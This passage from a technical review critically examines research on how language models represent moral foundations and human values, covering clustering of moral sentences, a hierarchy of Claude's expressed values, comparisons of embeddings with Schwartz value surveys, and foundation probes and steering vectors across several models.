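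There are 20 ways to choose three foundations out of six. But choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing loyalty, authority and sanctity, so only ten divisions are distinct. The p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the theory's. Even if the theory's division had the largest gap, the p-value would be 0.10. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, so the test could not have given a significant result with any data.

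The author acknowledges this and describes the result as an absence of evidence. The p-values in OLMo-2 1B were between 0.40 and 0.80, so the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth. More sentences or layers would not lower the minimum possible p-value, because it depends only on the number of foundations. A theory with eight categories, divided four and four, would have 35 distinct divisions and a minimum of 0.029. Resampling the sentences to see how much the gap varies would have been more informative than the test.

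The result depends heavily on liberty, which the study counts as individualizing although the theory's original two groups did not include it. In the study's layer 7 tree, one main branch contains care and fairness, and the other contains loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Without liberty, the two branches match the theory's original groups exactly.

The cosines for the other five foundations support the same conclusion. In layer 7, they average 0.283 within the original groups and 0.241 between them, a gap of 0.042 instead of 0.005. There are ten ways to divide five foundations into a pair and a trio. The original division has the largest gap in layer 0, where the directions are less reliable, and the second-largest in layers 7 and 15, where pairing care with sanctity gives the largest.

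This changes how to read the negative result, but it is far from proof that the model has the two groups, since the minimum p-value is still 0.10 and these are only three layers. The study's clearest finding is that liberty does not group with care and fairness in these models. People may also separate liberty from those two, since it fell outside the main branch in Landy and Bartels's human tree.

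### What the clusters follow

If the clusters of moral sentences don't match the foundations, something else may be separating them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that clustering recovers "the shared moral-salience structure", meaning the component that all the foundations have in common. This can't be right as it stands. Every sentence in the clustering was moral, and a component that all of them share cannot tell them apart. If the same vector m is part of every activation, the difference between two sentences is

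(a + m) − (b + m) = a − b

The distances between sentences are the same with or without m. K-means uses only distances, so it would return the same clusters.

In a weaker version of the claim, the clusters might separate strongly moral sentences, such as those about murder, from milder ones, such as those about a broken promise. The study could test this by measuring how far each sentence lies along the shared direction and comparing the clusters, but it reports no such test.

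Topic and style are at least as plausible an explanation, and the matched pairs offer a good way to check. The neutral sentences have much the same topics and structures as their moral partners but no moral content. If clustering the neutral sentences puts the same pairs together, then moral content is not what separates them. A researcher could also subtract each neutral activation from its moral partner and cluster the differences, which would remove much of what the two sentences share. Given the low silhouette scores, it is also possible that the sentences form one continuous cloud and the clusters don't reflect any real grouping.

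The study's dilemmas show how strongly style can affect clustering. Claude wrote 300 short scenarios, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. A probe for each pair gave 15 more directions. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered these with the six foundation directions, the foundations formed a cluster of their own.

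The dilemmas probably separated from the other sentences because they are little stories, while the others are plain statements. When the analysis kept only the part of each direction within the space spanned by the six foundations, the separation disappeared. Sanctity, for example, grouped with dilemmas about sanctity. Someone who saw only the first tree might have concluded that the model represents moral conflict separately from moral principle.

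The dilemmas do contain some moral structure. Pairs of dilemmas that shared a foundation had an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for pairs that didn't (permutation test, p = 0.0001). A dilemma's two relevant foundations accounted for about 12% of its direction, while unrelated pairs of foundations accounted for about 4%. The remaining 88% includes everything the two foundations leave out, so it could easily be the narrative style that dominated the tree, although the author takes it as a sign that the model represents moral tension itself.

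Topic also dominates the results of *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which grouped a model's neurons by descriptions of what they respond to. For the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, the largest groups concerned medicine and science (172 neurons), trains (113), mathematics (110), law (89) and the Bible (82). The list was similar when the prompt involved pushing a person instead, although people judge that case quite differently. Descriptions of neurons can be misleading, and a group for sports vocabulary was among the ten largest for 8 of 17 prompts, some of which had nothing to do with sports. Still, moral questions evidently activate many neurons that respond to subjects other than morality.

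Reblitz-Richardson ran a preliminary test of whether OLMo-2 7B uses the foundation directions. Removing a foundation's direction affected the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of text about the others. Adding the direction pushed the output towards that foundation, most strongly when the amount added took the activations far from their normal range. The study did not compare these effects with those of random directions, so the results do not yet show that the model uses these directions.

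### A hierarchy of values from conversations

The best-known recent hierarchy comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in conversations with users during one week in February 2025. The study began with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named each value in the assistant's replies, using one to four words, such as "patient autonomy". This produced 3,307 different values.

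The researchers then arranged these values in a hierarchy, with 266 groups above the individual values, 26 above those and five at the top. They chose the four levels and five top categories in advance, so neither number is a finding. A formula set targets of about 380 and 44 groups for the two levels in between. The final numbers were lower, presumably because the process merged groups that were too similar.

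Embeddings played a smaller part than the word "clustering" suggests. To build each level, the method went through these steps:

1. A sentence embedding model turned the items into vectors, and k-means sorted them into neighbourhoods.
2. The method generated candidate descriptions of broader groups from each neighbourhood and the items just outside it.
3. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed duplicates and made the descriptions more distinct.
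4. The method assigned every item to the most suitable broader group, then wrote new names and descriptions based on what each group contained.

Finally, the researchers reviewed every group by hand and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong. K-means therefore mainly determined which values were considered together. The broader categories came from written descriptions, and an item could end up in a group outside its original neighbourhood. The branching points therefore have a meaning from the start, but the hierarchy also partly reflects how a language model categorizes values.

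These are the five top categories, with their shares of all the values expressed:

| Category | Share | Examples of groups within it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, business effectiveness |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Critical thinking, clarity and precision |
| Social | 21.4% | Empathy and understanding, peace and nonviolence |
| Protective | 13.9% | Protecting vulnerable entities, security and stability |
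| Personal | 11.1% | Autonomy, authentic moral identity |

This scheme scatters moral concepts across its categories. It divides what Moral Foundations Theory calls care between "empathy", a social value, and the protection of the vulnerable, a protective one. It splits dignity the same way, into "respect and dignity" and "protecting human rights and dignity". Most of the hierarchy concerns good service, which makes sense for an assistant whose most frequent values were helpfulness and professionalism. The five categories should therefore not be read as the basic kinds of moral concern.

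The conversations determined which values were on the list but apparently not how they were arranged. The embedding model was given short labels, so two values that Claude always expressed together would end up close only if their labels had similar meanings. One group contains "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy", which share a word but come from quite different situations. It also contains "freedom" and "anti-authoritarianism", so the grouping was not based on spelling alone.

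Huang and colleagues had reviewers check the values Claude extracted from a sample of 80 conversations, and the reviewers agreed with Claude in 98.8% of them. This check did not cover the hierarchy, for which the researchers report no comparison with other groupings and no repeated runs. They say only that the hierarchy seems to have some conceptual coherence, especially at the top. They also warn that using Claude to study Claude may introduce bias, for example by making helpfulness easier to find. The hierarchy is useful for browsing thousands of labels, but it is weak evidence about how moral concepts are related.

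### How little work there is on moral words

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 cluster moral words, as researchers have mostly moved on to sentences, conversations and activations. The closest recent examples are *Values in the Wild* and the hierarchy of 2,288 value terms in *Growth First, Care Second?*, and both include many values that are not moral. Nobody seems to have embedded a balanced list of virtues, vices and thin terms with several current models and compared the resulting trees with human judgments and with trees from plain word counts.

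Psychologists have an older way to find structure in value words, which *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts to language models. Psychologists collect terms from dictionaries, remove synonyms and obscure words, ask people to rate themselves or others on the rest, and look for factors in the ratings. "Ambition" and "wealth" might form one factor because people who want one often want the other, whether or not the words appear in similar sentences. An embedding could group the same words because business journalists use both, so the two methods could agree for different reasons.

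## Studies that compare embeddings with human value surveys

Embeddings of questionnaire items can arrange human values in roughly the same circle as people's answers do. The match is well above chance, but it is closer for the broad arrangement than for the exact order of neighbouring values. The researchers also supplied the value categories. The main doubt is that psychologists wrote the items to express the theory, so an embedding may recover little more than the items' wording.

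### Coordinates in place of respondents

Suppose 1,000 people rate 57 statements about what matters to them. Each statement then has a list of 1,000 ratings, and psychologists correlate these lists to see which statements the same people endorse. An embedding also gives each statement a list of numbers, so researchers can correlate those lists in the same way, with coordinates in place of respondents, and compare the two sets of correlations.

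As with single value words, the two tables could agree for different reasons, because the ratings depend on what people want and the embeddings depend on the content of the sentences.

The design of these studies comes from personality research, which has long relied on the lexical hypothesis. This is the idea that the words people use to describe each other reflect the important differences between them. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) put each trait adjective into a sentence about how someone's friends describe their personality, left two words blank beside the adjective, and used the vectors that a language model computed for the blanks. They compared the results with a 1996 study in which people rated themselves and others on 435 adjectives.

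The first three factors resembled those in the human ratings, with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. This coefficient is the cosine between two lists of loadings, so 1 means the same pattern. Researchers usually find five factors in such ratings, but the other two, neuroticism and openness, appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The structure hardly changed when Cutler and Condon used 1,710 or even 18,000 adjectives. Nobody has collected human ratings of 18,000 adjectives, however, so the accuracy of the structure for the longest list can't be checked.

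Later studies embedded whole questionnaire items and had trouble with opposites. People who agree that they are meticulous tend to disagree that they are careless, so the ratings correlate negatively, but the embeddings of two such sentences rarely have a negative similarity. One team retrained its model on contradictory sentences, and another ignored the signs. Neither solution suits the value circle well, because researchers want a method that works with any model without retraining, and ignoring the signs loses information about which values oppose each other, which is what the theory is about.

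### The circle from 57 items

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) applied the design to Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. The questionnaire divides the circle into 19 narrow values, such as concern for nature or obedience to rules, and has three items for each. Each item briefly describes a person, for example someone who wants their country to be secure and stable, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them.

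Pellert and colleagues embedded all 57 items with five models, averaging the male and female versions of each item. They subtracted the average of the 57 vectors from each vector, then averaged the three items for each value. This gave 19 vectors, which form 171 pairs. They compared the correlations between these vectors with the correlations between people's ratings, pooled over 49 countries.

The two sets of figures correlated at 0.74, so one explains 55% of the variance in the other. The reported interval of 0.66 to 0.80 matches the standard formula for 171 independent pairs. But the pairs aren't independent, because each value appears in 18 of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

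The researchers also used multidimensional scaling to draw a two-dimensional map from each table, then rotated one map to align with the other. Power fell roughly opposite the three kinds of universalism, and self-direction roughly opposite conformity, as the theory predicts. Congruence between the maps was 0.88 on one dimension and 0.82 on the other. A common rule of thumb counts 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, so 0.82 is slightly too low to qualify. With PCA instead of multidimensional scaling, similar values still clustered, but the shape was less circular.

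These results come from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of the five models. Pellert and colleagues included it because it led a public ranking of open embedding models, so they did not simply search for a model that fit. Among the other models, Google's Gemini embedding model scored 0.72 and 0.78, and a model trained specifically on personality items scored 0.53 and 0.26.

The paper's claim that embeddings match human data rests partly on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for one value correlate. Alpha averaged 0.77 for the best embeddings, 0.70 for people's ratings and about −0.05 for random vectors. The pattern across values was also similar, with concern for nature highest in both sources and humility lowest, at 0.46 in the embeddings and 0.47 in the ratings. The embeddings' higher average does not mean that they measure values better, because three sentences about the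 environment, for example, are bound to share vocabulary, which can raise alpha.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) asked 72 people and eight language models to rate 270 emotional situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant each was. People and models arranged the emotions in broadly similar ways, but the models' ratings varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions. The study used ratings of emotions, not embeddings of values, but a correlation between two similarity tables could hide the same kind of difference because it ignores how spread out the figures in each table are.

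Pellert and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 45% could come from real differences between the two sources, noise in people's answers, or bias in the models' training text. Random noise is probably a small part, because pooling 49 countries averages most of it out. It is unclear how much of the 55% comes from the most obvious pairs. In eight pairs among the 19 values, both values are subtypes of the same broader value, such as power over people and power over resources, and the study does not report the correlation without these pairs.

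### What subtracting the average does

The 57 items all describe what is important to somebody, in much the same sentence pattern, so their raw embeddings share a large component. If yᵢ is the embedding of item i and ȳ is the average of all 57, the centred vector is

xᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ

The centred vectors always add up to zero, and this guarantees some negative similarities. The squared length of their sum is zero, and multiplying it out gives

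0 = (sum of the 57 squared lengths) + (sum of the dot products of all ordered pairs)

Centred vectors sum to zero. If all 57 have length 1, the dot products over the 57 × 56 = 3,192 ordered pairs must therefore add up to −57, so the average cosine is −57/3,192 = −1/56, or about −0.018. If the lengths differ, the average dot product is still negative. The 19 value vectors also sum to zero, since each is an average of three items, so their average dot product is negative too. If they have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/18, or about −0.056.

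Random vectors would give the same averages. With only two items, centring always produces a cosine of −1, so "kindness" and "compassion" would appear as perfect opposites in a questionnaire that contained nothing else. If all 57 items had equal lengths and every raw cosine between different items were 0.9, every centred cosine between them would be −1/56, even though no value would oppose any other in particular.

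What can be informative is which pairs come out negative. The dot product of two centred vectors is

xᵢ · xⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ − yᵢ · ȳ − yⱼ · ȳ + ȳ · ȳ

A pair is therefore positive only if the two items are more similar than expected from how similar each is to the questionnaire as a whole. Whether two values appear opposed thus depends on which items are in the questionnaire. If most items were about security and obedience, for example, stimulation and universalism might look alike simply because both differ from the rest.

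Centring also magnifies differences. If the average raw cosine is 0.9, the gaps between pairs grow about tenfold. Pellert and colleagues report that centring widened the range of similarities by an average of 262%, 207% and 148% in three personality questionnaires. This widening is mostly a result of the arithmetic, and they did not check whether the right items in those questionnaires had become opposites.

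The correlation of 0.74 is better evidence because the forced negative average could not have produced it. Lowering every similarity by the same amount leaves a correlation unchanged. A correlation this high requires the low similarities to fall on the pairs that people also tend not to endorse together.

### Looking for the circle in activations

Two studies looked for the circle in models' activations while the models produced or processed answers. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' responses to 26,334 questions from real users. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to separate the responses that expressed the value from those that did not. They then subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. They did this once with a prompt telling the model to prioritise the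 value and once without such a prompt, and called the direction common to both results the value's shared axis.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two principal components of the ten shared axes accounted for 72.5% of the variance. Ten centred vectors can vary in at most nine dimensions, so an even spread would put only 22% of the variance in two components. The axes therefore lie close to a plane. But points in a plane can be in any order, so this percentage alone doesn't show that the axes form a circle.

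Han and colleagues tested the order by rotating and scaling the points to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. They did the same with random directions and with shuffled value labels. A perfect fit scores 1:

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four broad groups of values* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
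| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| *Ten values* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The high scores for four groups are less impressive when compared with chance. Four points can go around a circle in only three different orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so shuffled labels give the right order a third of the time. Ten values are a much harder test because they have 181,440 possible orders. On that test, the shared axes beat the shuffled labels in all three models, but in two of them they did hardly better than random directions, which contain no information about values. Only the larger Qwen model gives much support for the full circle.

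Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, found clearer signs of it. They used about 26,400 questions covering 20 values. Each question had one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. About 97% of the questions came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. Those arguments came from sources such as newspaper editorials, political discussions and religious texts. The remaining questions came from psychological questionnaires.

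The study compared several ways of constructing a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for neutral answers from the average for value-expressing answers. For most questions, people had written the value-expressing answer and a language model the neutral one, so all 20 vectors could include the same difference in writing style. Centring the vectors by subtracting their average makes sense here because it removes whatever they share.

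The researchers then compared the cosines of all 190 pairs of values with the theory's predictions. Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18 degrees apart, so values k steps apart should have a cosine of cos(18° × k). In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the rank correlation with these predictions was 0.46 for the simple method, 0.51 for a variant that uses a sparse autoencoder, and 0.22 for the average activations of the value-expressing answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for the simple method and 0.24 for the average activations.

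The circle did not appear in steering vectors from three methods that search directly for a direction that changes the model's choices, which scored between −0.05 and 0.12. With the simple method, larger versions of Qwen3.5 fit the circle better, with scores rising from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.46 for the 9B model. The instruction-tuned 9B model scored only 0.24. This may partly explain the weak fit that Han and colleagues found, since their main tests all used instruction-tuned models.

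The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, overstate the evidence because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent. A better control would keep the circular shape and shuffle the order of the values around it. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) sets up this comparison for a system that detects values in text. It also includes an alternative geometry based only on how often annotators assigned two values to the same text. This alternative would also be useful for steering vectors.

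Abootorabi and colleagues also tested for the individualizing and binding groups of Moral Foundations Theory, using 1,200 examples based on Reddit comments. With the simple method, foundations in the same group had cosines about 0.10 higher than those in different groups in both models, compared with about 0.001 higher for plain activations. They report no p-value, and a permutation test would again have too few divisions to reach significance. Care and equality form one group and the other four foundations form the second, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. The result is mild evidence for a split that the OLMo probe directions did not show, but it could also reflect which topics Reddit users discuss.

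### Whether the items' wording explains the match

Psychologists wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire to express Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, then spent decades refining it and discarding items that did not work well. Items for neighbouring values may resemble each other because the psychologists had this circle in mind when they wrote them. An embedding could recover the circle from the text of the items without containing any other information about human values.

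The human answers might also partly follow the wording. Someone who agrees with one statement will usually agree with another that means almost the same thing. Pellert and colleagues cite work going back at least to 2014 on how the semantic similarity of survey items shapes response statistics. The embeddings and the ratings could agree partly because both depend on the wording of the same 57 sentences.

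The models may also have memorised the questionnaire, since it is freely available online and may have been in their training text. Pellert and colleagues think this is not a serious problem because they never told the models what structure they were looking for. That reply is not very convincing, because if the training text discussed the items for benevolence and universalism together, the embeddings of those items could become similar without any hint from the researchers.

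The simplest version of the objection, that shared words alone produce the circle, doesn't fit the results very well, because all five models received the same items and their fit to the human map still varied widely. A direct test would be to compare the items by simple word counts and see how much of the 0.74 remains. Pellert and colleagues compared their embeddings only with random vectors, which rules out chance as an explanation but doesn't rule out shared wording.

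Cutler and Condon reject the objection altogether for personality. They argue that, under the lexical hypothesis, word meanings and people's judgments have the same structure, so it is no problem if a language model captures meanings. This argument is more convincing for adjectives, which nobody invented to fit a theory, than for purpose-written items, and it assumes much of what needs testing. They add that differences between the two structures may reflect valid distinctions between psychology and linguistics. If agreement supports the method but disagreement does not count against it, the comparison is a weak test of the method.

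Paraphrasing can separate the meaning of a text from its exact words. Abootorabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite every question and answer, then repeated the analysis. With the simple method, the fit to the circle stayed at 0.46 in Qwen and moved from 0.50 to 0.49 in Llama. With the sparse autoencoder method, it fell from 0.51 to 0.44 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.39 in Llama. So the exact wording matters little for the fit. But most of the rewritten texts were not questionnaire items, and nobody seems to have repeated the 57-item test with paraphrases. A faithful paraphrase would also keep the meaning the questionnaire's designers chose, so it could answer only the narrower form of the objection.

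Free text is a stronger test because its writers were not trying to illustrate Schwartz's theory. But the labels in the argument collection still depend on the theory, because annotators sorted the arguments into Schwartz's categories. They could also give one argument several values. Suppose two values had 200 arguments each, 100 of them in common. Once the component common to all texts is removed, the average activations for the two values would have a cosine of about 0.5, even if the arguments were otherwise unrelated. The vectors would then partly reflect how the annotators thought the values overlapped.

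When Abootorabi and colleagues preferentially selected arguments with a single label, the simple method's fit fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. The fit for plain activations also fell, to about 0.12 in both models. The change in examples may explain part of the drop, but the reduced overlap between labels is also a plausible cause. About half of the arguments still had several labels, so the test does not show how much of the circle would remain without overlap.

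*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* compares embeddings with human ratings of ordinary words, which, unlike purpose-written items, were not written to express a theory. The ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. Across the 28 scales, the ratings correlated at between 0.3 and 0.7 with the words' positions in the embeddings. The relations between scales matched better, with a correlation of 0.82 for Gemma 3 12B. This fell to 0.73 when the relations in the embeddings were calculated from the model's whole vocabulary instead of the survey words.

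This is good evidence that embeddings capture relations between meanings beyond any questionnaire's wording. It does not show that they capture which values occur together in the same person, because the respondents described words, not themselves. A general difference between good and bad could also account for much of the 0.82. Removing that component from both sources and comparing the rest would show how much the finer relations contribute. The two sources differ on the second component, which runs from weak to strong in the ratings but from bland to colourful in Gemma's embeddings.

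Survey items from rival theories would test the categories as well as the wording. Loyalty is a good case because Schwartz's survey and Moral Foundations Theory place it differently. A researcher could give both sets of items to the same respondents, embed the items together, and see whether the embeddings predict which values each loyalty item goes with in the respondents' answers. *Steering Geometry* used questionnaire items from 44 instruments, many based on different theories. But a language model first assigned each item to one of Schwartz's values and dropped the unclear cases, which removed the most informative disagreements.

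Differences between countries offer another test. If people in two countries answer the same items in the same language, but their answers have different structures, wording cannot explain the difference. A single English embedding could match both structures only approximately. Pellert and colleagues propose comparing models with each of the 49 countries separately, but have so far reported only the pooled comparison.

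### Why a circle may be easier to recover than a tree

Clusters of moral sentences barely matched the moral foundations, yet embeddings of value items matched the circle fairly well. One reason is that researchers supplied the categories in the value studies. Pellert and colleagues used the official scoring key to decide which three items to average, and the activation studies used labels. These studies therefore tested only how the values were arranged, whereas the clustering algorithms had to find the categories. An equivalent test would cluster the 57 items without the key and check whether they fall into the right groups of three.

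A tree is also more sensitive to errors than a circle. On an evenly spaced circle, every value has two equally close neighbours, so tiny errors decide which one shares its branch in the tree. With 19 values, the cosine similarity is 0.95 between immediate neighbours and 0.79 between values two steps apart. If every similarity had a random error of about 0.15, the similarities would still correlate at about 0.98 with those of a perfect circle, but many neighbours would have changed places.

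Under the same assumptions, the correlation would fall to 0.74 only when the errors reached about 0.6, several times the difference between neighbouring values and values two steps apart. This is a rough guide at best to the result from Pellert and colleagues, because people's answers don't form a perfectly even circle. But a model could reach that correlation by getting the main oppositions right, even if it got much of the local order wrong.

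Two broad contrasts may be enough to produce the overall circle of values: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) versus concern for others. If an embedding captures these two contrasts and little else, scaling its vectors to equal length automatically puts every value on a circle. Recovering a tree with the right lower branches would need many finer distinctions.

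*Steering Geometry* scored the same vectors against both the circle and the hierarchy. For the hierarchy, it set the distance between two values at 1 if they belonged to the same family, 2 if they shared only a broader group, 5 if they had no clear relation, and 10 if their groups were opposed. The best vectors in Qwen scored 0.51 for the circle and 0.39 for the hierarchy. But the families and groups are mostly made up of neighbouring values on the circle, so vectors arranged in a plain circle would also score well on the hierarchy. Hedonism, humility and face (concern for one's public image) each belong to two broader groups, which a strict tree does not allow.

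A proper comparison would fit a tree and a circle to some of the similarities and test which one better predicts the rest. Pellert and colleagues list questionnaires with a hierarchical structure among the cases they have yet to test.

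## Studies that use labelled probes and interventions

Researchers have used labelled examples to find directions for five moral foundations in 14 language models. Adding these directions to the activations changes how the models answer questionnaires, so the distinctions are present at least weakly. These results do not show that the models' own representations divide morality into these five foundations. Steering along separate directions also does not show that a model uses a hierarchy that groups them.

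Labelled examples of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity can yield five directions that separate new texts without showing that morality has those five foundations. Labelling wrongdoing by where it happens (at work, at home, at school, online or on a train) would also yield five directions. These would probably separate new texts quite well because each setting has its own vocabulary, but they would not show that morality has one foundation per setting.

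### Foundation directions in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study. The January version covered two instruction-tuned models. A later revision covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models (14 in total) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Yu's team started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing such as a teenager chuckling at an amputee on the subway. GPT-5-mini expanded the set to about 200 per foundation, plus about 200 breaches of social norms that are not moral violations, and human experts reviewed the results. Each foundation's direction is a difference between two averages, scaled to length 1:

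v = (average activation for the foundation) − (average activation for the social norms)

The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. A post's score is the dot product of its activation and v. If the care direction captures care in general, care posts should score higher than non-moral posts. This is a harder test than using held-out vignettes, because Reddit posts are a very different kind of text.

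The study compares two groups of scores using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The revised version divides this distance by the spread of scores within the groups. If the two distributions have the same shape, the result is the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

For the base models, the median separation ranged from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.39 for authority. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average across foundations, at 0.59. These gaps are modest. A random authority post outscored a random comparison post about 61% of the time, and a random loyalty post did so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, the moral dictionaries that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored between 54% and 69%, and their trained language model scored between 83%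 and 85%. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, but the directions do not seem to detect foundations any better than word lists do.

The January version used raw distances, which rose steeply in the last few layers. The researchers took this as a sign that moral foundations crystallise there. But activations also get longer in later layers, and doubling the length of every activation would double the raw distance without making the posts easier to tell apart. The researchers make this point in the revised version and use the scaled distance for their comparisons.

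Some directions pointed the wrong way. In the late layers of three of the four Llama models, fairness posts scored lower on the fairness direction than the comparison posts did. Similar reversals were frequent for several foundations in the middle layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

### Choosing the best layer

These reversals barely affect the headline figures because, for each model and foundation, the study discards every layer where the direction has the wrong sign. It then reports the largest separation among the remaining layers. Selecting layers this way favours a positive result.

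Noise is part of the problem. If a direction carried no information and the random error in each layer were 0.05, the best of 32 independent layers would still show a separation of about 0.10. This effect is smaller when neighbouring layers have similar activations, as they do here, and using many posts would reduce the error.

Discarding the reversed layers is more serious. Two groups of posts usually differ in topic, length and tone, so almost any direction will separate them a little. A random direction is as likely to put the care posts below the others as above them. But even with only five effectively independent layers, random directions would have the expected sign in at least one layer 31 times out of 32. Choosing the layer on half the posts and measuring the separation on the other half would remove the noise but not this problem, because a real difference in topic would appear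 in both halves.

A fairer comparison would apply the same selection to random directions and to directions from vignettes with shuffled labels. The separations would count as evidence only to the extent that they exceeded the separations these directions produced. The reversed layers should also count as failures of the direction.

Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures of separation, and the results correlated with the originals at 0.998 and 0.975 across the base models. They kept the layers that the first measure had selected, so this check supports their choice of measure but not their choice of layer.

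### How the five foundations relate

The researchers compared foundations with each other by building a direction for each pair, such as the average for care vignettes minus the average for authority vignettes. They measured how well each direction separated Reddit posts labelled with the two foundations in its pair, again using the best layer with the expected sign.

Loyalty and authority were close to merging in all 14 models, with separations from 0.06 in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in every model except the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Sanctity was isolated in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the separation from authority was 0.82 for sanctity and 0.07 for loyalty. Only the Qwen3 family partly departed from this pattern, and in its instruction-tuned version sanctity was fairly close to care, at 0.19.

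The closeness of loyalty and authority fits the individualizing/binding split, since both are binding foundations. The other two results go against it, because the split would group fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. The study instead suggests that fairness, loyalty and authority form one group, while care and sanctity each form their own.

The result for loyalty and authority is the most convincing, since the selection rule picks the layer most favourable to separating them and the separation is still tiny. This could be because the models represent loyalty and authority in much the same way, or because the direction from the vignettes does not carry over to Reddit. The second explanation is quite plausible, since loyalty was also the hardest foundation to tell from non-moral text. A classifier trained on the labelled posts could help to decide between the two.

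In January, the researchers attributed the tight cluster in Llama to instruction tuning. Training that rewards a model for avoiding bias, following instructions and being helpful might merge fairness, authority and loyalty into a single kind of compliance. In the revised version, loyalty and authority also nearly merge in all seven base models, so instruction tuning is less likely to be the main cause. Ordinary text is a more likely source, especially since tweets and plain word counts also show the link. Instruction tuning may still tighten the cluster, because all three foundations were close together in three of the tuned models.

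The vignettes could also have introduced differences of their own. The instructions for generating new examples of emotional harm ruled out authority roles and conflicts between groups, and asked for strangers or people who barely know each other. This separates the foundations in principle, but if the authority vignettes are full of bosses and teachers, a direction from authority to care may partly detect whether a text mentions a hierarchy.

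The separations also can't be distances between points in one space, because the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. In the January figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, care is 0.56 from fairness, and fairness is 0.10 from loyalty, so care should be at most 0.66 from loyalty. The study reports 1.66. The figures conflict because the researchers measured each pair along a different axis. A clustering algorithm would still produce a tree from these figures, but the tree would not describe positions in any one space.

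In the January version, the researchers also took the separate directions as evidence that morality has several irreducible dimensions, against Schein and Gray's view that it rests on a single template of harm. That goes too far, because the researchers supplied the five categories themselves. In both versions, they also warned that the relations between the directions do not directly test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human morality.

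### Why the studies disagree about sanctity

Three studies place sanctity differently. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the study of OLMo models, paired it most often with care. Yu and colleagues found it isolated. Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reported a hierarchy consistent with Moral Foundations Theory, which groups sanctity with loyalty and authority.

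The first two results are closer than they look. In the January tables for both Llama and Qwen, sanctity is far from everything, but care is its nearest neighbour. Average-linkage clustering, which merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, first joins fairness, loyalty and authority. These are the distances that decide what happens next:

| Possible merge | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
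|---|---|---|
| Care with sanctity | 1.182 | 8.808 |
| Care with the other three | 1.178 | 8.967 |
| Sanctity with the other three | 2.301 | 17.520 |

The Qwen tree pairs care with sanctity, as many of the OLMo trees did, and the Llama tree comes within 0.004 of the same pairing. The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. The OLMo pairing may likewise have joined two outliers, since the cosine between care and sanctity was below average in OLMo too.

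The remaining difference could come from how the studies estimate closeness. The OLMo study took the cosine between separately trained probe directions, which ignores how far the moral sentences lie from the neutral ones. Suppose each pair of directions for care, authority and sanctity has a cosine of 0.25, but care and authority sentences shift the activations 1 unit from neutral while sanctity sentences shift them 3 units. The distance between care and authority is then √(1 + 1 − 0.5) = 1.22, and the distance between care and sanctity is √(1 + 9 − 1.5) = 2.92. Sanctity would look isolated on a measure of distance even though all three cosines are equal.

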